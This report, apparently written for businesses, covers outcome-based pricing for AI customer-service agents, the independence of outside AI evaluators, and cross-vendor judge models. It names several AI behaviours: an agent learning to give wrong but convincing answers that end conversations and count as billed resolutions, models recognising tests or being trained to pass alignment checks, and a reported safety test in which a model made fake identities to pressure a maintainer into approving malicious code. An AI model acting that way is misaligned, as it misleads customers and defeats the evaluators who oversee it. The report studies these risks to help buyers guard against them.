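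Few buyers will worry about an extra 17 cents, but they might worry about the 100 customers. If 40 of them phone instead and each call costs the buyer $8, the total rises to $983, or $1.73 per solved problem. The other 60 may have taken their business elsewhere, a loss that doesn't appear in any service budget.

There is little evidence on how large *g* is in practice. If it were 30%, a buyer at Fin's price would pay $1.41 per real resolution.

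### Persuading the customer to stop asking

Under these contracts the vendor gains less from impressing the buyer, but it gains whenever the buyer's customers stop asking. Suppose a policyholder asks an insurer's AI agent whether a leaking pipe is covered. The agent politely and wrongly says no, citing a clause number, and the policyholder thanks it and leaves. This counts as a confirmed resolution, so the claims handler who would have spotted the mistake never sees the case.

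This can happen without anyone intending it. A vendor might test two versions of its agent on 1,000 conversations each. Suppose the first solves 570 problems and 100 customers give up, while the second solves 560 and 130 give up. If customers who give up are billed as resolutions, the second version earns $19.80 more at Fin's price despite solving ten fewer problems, and a vendor that keeps the version with the higher resolution rate will choose it. Training on the billed count could have the same effect, much as training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

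No published evidence shows a vendor's agent learning to discourage customers. By default, Fin passes visibly frustrated customers to staff without charge, which costs Intercom money and so counts in Intercom's favor. The risk is still worth planning for, because the buyer isn't present in these conversations and a discouraged customer leaves little evidence.

Economists worked out the general problem long before AI agents existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with two tasks when the employer can measure only one. If both tasks compete for the worker's attention, a bonus for the measured one draws effort away from the other. A teacher paid by test scores, for instance, may spend less time on curiosity and more on drills. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risky pay, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

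bonus = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is what one more unit of the measured work is worth to the employer, *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured work, and *s* is how much unmeasured work the employer loses for each extra unit of measured work. If one more counted resolution saves the insurer $4 of staff time, but pursuing it costs $3 in wrong or discouraging answers, the insurer should pay $1 for it. If the damage reaches $4, the insurer should pay a fixed fee and no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that fixed pay can be best even when the employer has a good measure of one task and the worker responds strongly to bonuses.

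Holmstrom (2018) notes in his Nobel lecture that the "effort" in such models need not be literal, so it can include a vendor's choice of what to train its product for. The result depends on *s*. If the vendor raises its resolution count by giving the agent better information, customers also get more accurate answers, so *s* is negative and paying per resolution works well. That probably describes an agent that is new and makes many mistakes. Once the vendor has made the easy improvements, many of the remaining cases will be hard or have an honest answer that disappoints the customer. In those cases, a smooth reply may be an easier way to end the conversation than an accurate one.

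### Safeguards and what they cost

A buyer can start by counting what it can itself. In Redress Compliance's *Salesforce Licensing Mastery Session 13*, a licensing adviser notes that a buyer can list its users but can't independently count conversations, because the vendor's platform decides when one has occurred. The platform also decides when a case has been resolved. According to Mitchell, many contact centers call a case resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within 30 days, ten times as long as Zendesk waits. Some vendors will negotiate their definitions. Kirkpatrick (2026) reports in *Zendesk Bets on Autonomous AI Agents & Outcome Pricing* that Zendesk tailors its definitions to large clients, though his firm does paid work for technology companies.

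Contracts that pay only for results take time to negotiate. Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing* warns that buyer and vendor must agree on measures and connect their tracking systems, which brings in finance and legal staff. A 30-day wait before payment also delays the vendor's income and makes it pay for repeat calls it didn't cause, such as those about a late parcel. The vendor will probably charge more per resolution to make up for this.

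The buyer should also audit a random sample. Fin and Zendesk both let clients look up the conversations behind the charges. If reviewers check 200 of a month's many thousands of conversations and find that 30 weren't resolved, the failure rate is 15%, give or take 5 points. At ten minutes each, the 200 checks take about 33 hours. Reviewers have to compare each answer with the customer's file, because a wrong answer that convinced the customer can also convince them.

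The audit matters only if the contract ties the bill to its result, for example by cutting the bill by the same 15%. Mansfield, who advises companies on software contracts, recommends putting the definitions, billing reports, a dispute process and a remedy into the order form. Salesforce's standard offer in a dispute is session counts and transcripts showing that it applied its rules correctly, which doesn't establish whether the customer's problem was solved.

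Transcripts also don't show what the customer did next, so the buyer needs to track repeat contacts across every channel. Intercom cancels a charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. But in a survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so the customers Fin failed are among the least likely to return and trigger a refund. To find them, the buyer has to match chats with phone calls and emails from the same person, which takes work on its records and sometimes a privacy review. The buyer also has to decide whether a second call concerns the same problem.

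Finally, the buyer can send a random share of customers straight to staff as a control group. Some people give up on human agents too, so without this comparison the insurer in the example might blame the product for all 100 lost customers. Detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 conversations in each group. The buyer has to pay staff to handle control-group cases that the product might have settled for a dollar, and those customers may wait longer.

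A contract can also combine a fixed fee with a smaller payment per resolution. In line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, this weakens the vendor's incentive to maximize the number of resolutions counted, but the buyer again pays something for a product that may not work.

### How common these contracts are

The best available figures come from HFS Research, an analyst firm that doesn't sell AI agents. *CX buyers want outcome-based pricing, yet their contracts still pay for effort* covers large companies that buy customer-experience services, with figures that Mitchell dates to July 2026. Only 5% have a contract based on outcomes or shared gains, although 76% are open to one. Another 36% pay mainly by unit, 36% by time and materials, and 13% under a hybrid. Small businesses that buy an agent from a price list probably use outcome-based pricing more, since Intercom alone counts more than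 7,000 teams on Fin.

*Stop buying AI like labor*, a survey by HFS Research conducted with the consulting firm EY, found that 39% of 304 very large companies had used outcome-based pricing in the past two years. The 5% figure is a better guide for customer service, because the HFS survey covers professional services such as consulting and counts companies that tried such a contract once together with those that rely on them.

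HFS Research blames measurement for the gap between interest in paying by outcome and its actual use, because buyers and vendors often can't both verify the result the buyer would pay for. In its survey with EY, 54% of companies said transparent, agreed definitions would make them more open to paying by outcome.

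## When can a buyer rely on an outside evaluator?

When a buyer and a vendor can't agree on how well a product works, they can ask an outsider to measure it. An outside evaluator has no past purchase to defend and hasn't spent months chatting with the product. But if the vendor pays the evaluator, chooses the tests and decides whether to publish the results, the buyer may learn little more from a good result than from a sales pitch.

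### Six kinds of evaluator

Outside evaluators check different things. Public rankings such as Arena show which models people prefer in general use. Benchmark firms such as Artificial Analysis run the same tests on many models. Sector tests use tasks from one profession, such as reviewing a contract or reading a patient's chart. Safety evaluators look for dangerous abilities and for behavior the developer didn't intend, and government institutes do similar work with public money. Auditors check whether a company does what it promised.

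The table shows typical arrangements, which vary by contract.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ranking | The site's investors and clients | Visitors, who write the questions | The site, though vendors may be able to hold back some scores |
| Benchmark firm | Subscribers and clients, sometimes including vendors | The firm | The firm |
| Sector test (law, medicine, finance) | The organizer, a sponsor or the vendors taking part | The organizer, usually with practitioners | The organizer, though vendors may be able to withdraw |
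| Safety evaluator | Donors or the AI company | The evaluator, within the access it gets | The evaluator, often after the company's redactions |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute | The institute, within its agreement with the company |
| Auditor | Usually the company under audit | The auditor and the company | Whoever the contract names |

Industry-specific tests come closest to a buyer's own work, but vendors can often opt out of them. Vals AI published a test of legal software in February 2025. Vendors chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew its product before publication, so law firms could use the results to compare only the products that remained.

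### Publishing the best of many tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how vendors used Arena, a site where visitors vote between two answers from unnamed models. The study covered 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Arena had let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested the most, with 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

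In the researchers' simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points. On Arena's scale, that gain raises a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%. Part of such a gain may be real improvement rather than luck, but the vendor didn't have to sell the version that had scored well, and Singh and colleagues note that the ranked model might not match the one customers could buy.

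Private testing also gave the same vendors more data on what Arena's visitors ask and prefer. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore climb the ranking by adapting to what Arena's visitors ask and prefer, which is little help to an insurer whose claims look nothing like their questions.

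Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after Arena seemed to show visitors Cohere's model less often than rival models. Cohere has a motive to find fault with Arena, but that motive doesn't affect the vote counts or the 27 versions.

Arena's organizers disputed the paper when it appeared, arguing that a provider that submits more models gets no unfair advantage because any provider may submit as many as it likes. That is a fair answer to a rival vendor, but it doesn't help a buyer, who sees one score and can't tell whether it came from the only model submitted or the best of 27.

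Arena later switched to a style-adjusted ranking, but this does not limit how many versions a provider can test privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private versions, for instance at three per provider at a time. In October 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world* used their findings to argue that preference rankings seem to measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users. A buyer can at least ask the vendor how many versions it tested and whether the ranked one is the one on sale.

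### Shopping for the kindest rater

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market in which sellers can collect several ratings and disclose only the most favorable. In this market, disclosed ratings are too high even when every agency is honest. The bias is small for simple assets, because the agencies mostly agree about them, and it grows with complexity. Competition among agencies makes it worse, because a seller with more agencies to choose from is more likely to get a high rating from one of them.

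AI products are closer to the complex assets. Suppose a vendor hires three honest evaluators and publishes the highest of their three scores. For a simple task with clear answers, the scores might have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the published score would be about 0.8 points too high on average. For a vaguer task, such as writing research memos, the standard deviation might be 10 points, and the published score would be about 8.5 points too high.

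In the model, letting investors commission the ratings reduces the bias but can destroy the market for them. Once one investor has paid for a rating, others may learn it for free, so few want to pay first. The same problem discourages a single insurer from paying for a thorough test of five claims products. Ten insurers could share the cost through their trade association, provided their claims are similar enough.

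Raters who depend on the seller may also become lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

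### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. The system had formal safeguards, including a limit of three years in a row with one audit firm and the threat of losing certification. But some plants could buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it costs to take the readings, so some auditors probably took none.

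The researchers worked with the state regulator and enrolled all 473 plants due for such audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half of them for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
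3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the agency would visit.
4. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The reform cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reform, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people. Average pollution at plants under the reform fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

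The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed, although some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. An AI benchmark is just as easy to repeat, but no instrument directly measures a model's safety.

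An insurer that hires its own evaluator can copy most of the design. It can pay a flat fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, and have someone else re-score 40 of the 200 test tasks without telling the evaluator which ones. If the evaluator wrongly passed 10% of the tasks, the recheck has about a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake.

### Who decides what the report contains?

Safety evaluators have the hardest time staying independent because they need access to material that belongs to the company they are evaluating. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI agreed days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies were privately asking for more control than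 their public statements suggested.

The companies said they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, because under "embedded evaluation" evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. The talks covered having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the story, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies sought strict control until at least October 5. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

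Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and findings and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has cut a lot.

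The worry about leaks is reasonable. In August METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

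METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator's freedom to publish and its access to evidence can differ. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or cut any part. Anthropic cut nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report.

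According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), newer terms gave six METR staff employee-like access, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can still require redactions, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say that the redactions mattered. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

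Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists other pressures that METR disclosed. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, so an evaluator that takes no money from a vendor can still depend on it for access.

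Other evaluators accept money from the developers they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to want the technology to look safe.

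Anthropic sets out its criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators need expertise, and they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic still chooses which evaluators meet them.

### The December 2026 commitment

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had set dates for promises they made in a September accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the central promise, to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls, including stopping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by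 January 31, 2027, and an independent committee of each board should aim to meet by then to review compliance.

AI labs' promises to hire safety auditors are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The listed commitments also don't require auditors to publish anything or to test how well a product does a customer's work. A vendor could meet all of them and still sell an insurer a product that handles claims poorly.

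The commitment adds an outside pair of eyes, but it leaves in place most of what the Gujarat reform changed.

| Part of the Gujarat reform | AI safety evaluation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Not adopted. The companies choose their own |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Not adopted. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while METR takes no payment from Anthropic |
| Unannounced rechecks of a random sample | Not among the commitments, and redactions make outside rechecks difficult |
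| Pay tied to accuracy | Not among the commitments |

Outside evaluators' access has improved more than their incentives have. METR's staff can read internal data and interview employees, which is much more than an auditor in Gujarat got in three one-day visits a year. But access doesn't settle how to judge the evaluators' findings. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) examines how to make the results useful once evaluators have access. Huo's NPR report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), raises doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

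Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk that humans lose control of AI. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with a detailed standard. She argues that there are no agreed methods for measuring this risk, and that AI companies don't make standardized claims about it that an outsider could check. Training may also have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report, which are meant to show whether a model does what its developers intend. If she is right, even a completely independent auditor's signature will mean less in AI than in accounting for some time.

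### What a safety review tells a buyer

A safety review covers things a buyer can hardly test for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues also agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, and attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards. A buyer learns from these reviews how far an informed outsider accepts the vendor's account, and roughly why.

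Other findings are more directly useful to a buyer that gives a product access to its systems. Bot Mutiny reports that in a UK AI Security Institute test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. An insurer could respond by limiting which accounts its claims agent can create and which messages it can send without approval.

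The reviews don't show whether the product applies the right clause of a policy. A claims product can carry a negligible risk of catastrophe and still settle 30% of claims wrongly. A review also covers only certain models at a certain time. METR published its findings about the July 15 models on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. By then, the buyer may be using a newer model with the buyer's own instructions and files.

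Models may recognize a safety test, just as they may recognize a buyer's own test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. Buyers usually can't get this access, so they have good reason to leave that part of the testing to outside evaluators.

### Should serious builders skip outside tests?

Some companies see little use in outside tests. In a *TechRadar* opinion piece, *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, Wang (2026) presents in-house evaluation as the new way to get ahead of competitors. The best argument for this view is that outside tests rarely match a company's own tasks. For example, a product could lead a public ranking and still misread an insurer's policy documents from the 1990s.

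Evaluation researchers share much of that worry. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This result doesn't establish that the system can reason about mathematics like a human expert, which also takes abilities the test doesn't measure. The guide recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A buyer can ask the same questions when a vendor cites a leaderboard ranking as evidence that a product is ready for the buyer's claims department.

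But in-house testing can be just as weak. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), who study the law of AI governance, include internal demonstrations and short-term tests among the methods that show little about real-world performance. Wang's advice is also aimed at builders. A vendor's in-house test may be excellent, but a buyer who relies on it is still relying on the seller's account of its own product. Buyers can run their own private task suites, but few have the resources to do so for every product on the market.

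Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them. How much weight an outside score deserves depends on how closely it tracks performance on the buyer's tasks. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two across products, and both follow a normal distribution, the outside score puts two randomly chosen products in the right order with probability

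1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π

A correlation of 0.3 gives 60%, which is little better than tossing a coin. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, 0.7 gives 75%, and 0.9 gives 86%. The probability is lower when the two products are similar in quality, as finalists usually are.

An outside score is therefore more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice. The insurer could use sector tests and benchmark results to cut 20 products to four, preferring evaluators that publish every result and that no vendor pays. It could then run its own 200 claims on those four. A misleading outside score could eliminate a good product, so it makes sense to keep one candidate that scored poorly but was built for insurance claims. If that candidate does well on the private suite, the insurer also learns that the outside scores are a poor guide to performance on its own work.

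## Does checking with another vendor's model help?

An outside evaluator tests a product at one moment, but another company's model can read every letter and note the product writes afterwards, for very little money. A buyer can use this second model in two ways. As a judge model, it scores the product's output or picks the better of two outputs. As a second opinion, it does the same task separately or reviews the finished work, and a person checks any case on which the two models disagree. Both uses depend on the second model making different mistakes from the product.

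### When a model grades its own answers

The easiest check is to have the product's own model grade its work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked an online clinical service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with names hidden and the order shuffled.

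Counting how often a model puts itself first would be unfair, because its answer may really be the best. The researchers' main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer:

*D* = (sum of the other judges' ranks) / (*J* − 1) − *r*

Here *J* is the number of judges, *r* is the rank the model gives its own answer, and rank 1 is best. If the other seven judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, *D* is 2. A good answer doesn't raise *D*, because every judge ranks the same text.

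On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight favored their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published win rates and average ranks imply that Sol put its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges put them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 was close to the maximum possible for it, because the other judges already placed its answers second on average.

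The 1.22 figure comes from 4,960 of the study's 13,760 judgments. Most of the rest concerned conversations with simulated patients, where the bias was 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Dropping the scoring criteria made no real difference. The study shows that judges favor their own work more than other judges do, but it doesn't show which judges are right, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers.

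Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the self-preference in earlier studies comes from uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, so it sometimes guesses and picks its own wrong one. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often voted for that answer nearly as readily as for their own. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, although the models were older and mostly small.

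Wrong answers that the judge accepts hurt the buyer, whether the cause is favoritism or the judge's lack of ability at the task. Switching to another vendor's model removes favoritism, but only a judge that is better at the task fixes the other errors. An insurer that replaces its product's self-check with a weaker model from a rival vendor may gain nothing.

### What names and labels add

Ansari and colleagues also repeated 200 of the questions with each answer's model named. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, which suggests that naming the models has little effect, but two other experiments found that labels matter a good deal.

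In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 judge 30 blog posts that the three models had written on ten topics. Claude chose its own posts as best 46.7% of the time when they were unlabeled and 60% when they were correctly labeled. When the same posts carried Gemini's name, Claude chose them 18.5% of the time. The study is small, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance.

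*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then score the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the models no longer favored their own selections once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. But a selection labeled "your own" scored 0.43 points higher than the same selection labeled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true.

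These results are compatible, partly because Answer Rank Bias detects a label's effect only when the label sways the named model more than the other judges. Suppose that naming Claude moves its answer up one place with every judge, including Claude. Claude's ranking of its own answer and the other judges' average ranking both improve by one, so *D* stays the same even though the final ranking has changed. The labels also differed, since Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own, whereas a judge that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not connect the name with itself.

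The rest of the bias comes from the text itself. Medical answers carry a model's habits of style and reasoning, so a judge can favor answers like its own even without seeing a name. The story selections had no such style, and the bias disappeared when the names were hidden. A buyer therefore has to hide the names, which affect judge models as they do human reviewers, and also avoid judging a product with its own model.

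### How much more a second reviewer finds

Another model can also look for errors in finished work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude, done without the conversation that produced the work, together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

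The 14-point gain may not come from using a different vendor. GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer, since it found 64 errors in a single pass and Claude found 56. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces for which no review had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To separate the two explanations, a test would need pieces written by each model, with both models reviewing both sets.

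The headline figure is also based on a favorable set of runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The software that matched findings to errors used Korean descriptions of the errors, but most of Claude's reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings.

Using a weak outside model as the reviewer didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside model, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Cross-checking also takes staff time, because a person has to read every finding, and fewer than a third of those from Claude or GPT-5.4 matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real flaws.

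### Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

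To see how much this matters, suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a document. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share that each misses. With *ρ* = 0.5, that is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. Adding the second reviewer reduces the missed errors from 30% to 19.5%, about half the improvement the buyer would expect from independent reviewers.

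The same calculation can also estimate the correlation from observed misses. In Song's main run, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so the correlation was about 0.31. Part of that correlation probably arises because some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

Current judge models may be more alike than that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels of models pick the better of two answers in 400 cases with known verdicts. They express a panel's worth as a number of independent judges:

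*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors.

| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
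| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different vendors had the most correlated errors but also the best majority vote. Each was wrong in about 8% of cases, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of those shared mistakes may be faults in the answer key, since three accurate judges who all reject the official answer are sometimes right. The small models' errors were more independent but far more frequent. So a buyer should first choose accurate judges, and then avoid giving their agreement too much weight.

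Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem with nine somewhat older models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. On a second set of sentences, the panel's majority vote was less accurate than its best single judge, at 77.7% versus 84.2%.

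### Sending disagreements to a person

The insurer from the earlier examples could also have a second model settle every claim, and have staff review the claims where the two models disagree. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims, and the product and the second model each settle 300 wrongly. Suppose also that when both are wrong they give the same answer, and that staff always settle the disputed claims correctly.

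| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that go to staff | 420 | 210 |
| Product's errors that staff correct | 210 | 105 |
| Wrong settlements that remain | 90 | 195 |
| Error rate among claims the models agree on | 16% | 25% |

With correlated errors, the models agree on 79% of claims instead of 58%, so staff have half as much to review. But a quarter of the agreed claims are wrong, which is not much better than the product's 30% error rate without any check. On a dashboard, the higher agreement and smaller review load make the product look better.

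The check may catch more errors than that, because two models can settle the same claim wrongly in different ways. If they gave the same wrong answer in only 60% of the cases where both failed, as in Kim and colleagues' data, their disagreements would expose another 78 errors. The check works best on questions with many possible answers, such as an amount of money, and worst on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the policy covers the damage.

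Staff may not have time to check 210 claims. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a way to rank them. A second model reads the product's answer without writing one of its own, and software records how probable that model finds each word. Answers with less probable words get a higher suspicion score. On a set of exam questions, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the score was instead based on the first model's uncertainty about its own answer, the figure was 59%, partly because models can be certain and wrong.

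The method takes little computation, but Gorbett and Jana tested only small open models, and on a trivia test the first model's own uncertainty was often just as informative. They acknowledge that having the second model write a full answer works better, though it takes ten to a hundred times as much computation. For an insurance claim worth thousands of dollars, the full answer is probably worth paying for.

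### Judge models can be swayed too

Wording and presentation affect a judge model's choices, even though it isn't subject to fatigue or pressure to please colleagues. The clearest evidence comes from AI shopping agents, which choose products for people much as a judge model chooses between outputs.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had three models shop in a mock online store where prices, ratings, badges and positions varied at random. An endorsement badge from the store raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. All three models favored the top row of the page but preferred different columns, and telling them to ignore position didn't remove the effect. When another AI, told not to invent features, rewrote one product's description, that product's share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on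 average. Most individual rewrites had no clear effect, but a few added more than 15 points.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measured the sentence's influence. An expert endorsement offset an increase of about 20% for GPT-4o and under 2% for a Claude Sonnet model. GPT-4o also chose the first product in 56% of trials, and more often when the two differed little otherwise.

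Following an endorsement isn't necessarily a mistake, since the endorsement may carry real information. But a judge model may be unable to verify a product's remarks about its own work. If a claims letter says the product checked every clause, a judge without the policy can't tell whether it did. None of these experiments tested judges of business documents, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Length does matter in judging. In Ansari and colleagues' medical comparison, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better, and people also tend to vote for longer answers.

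### The other vendor's interest

The company behind the judge model may also want the buyer's business. There's no evidence that any vendor tunes its model to mark down competitors when it acts as a judge, but a buyer couldn't easily detect such tuning. A model can also be biased without anyone intending it, as with the coding models that favored their own makers' cloud services. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own company's models 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. That figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't show whether judges also favor other models from the same company.

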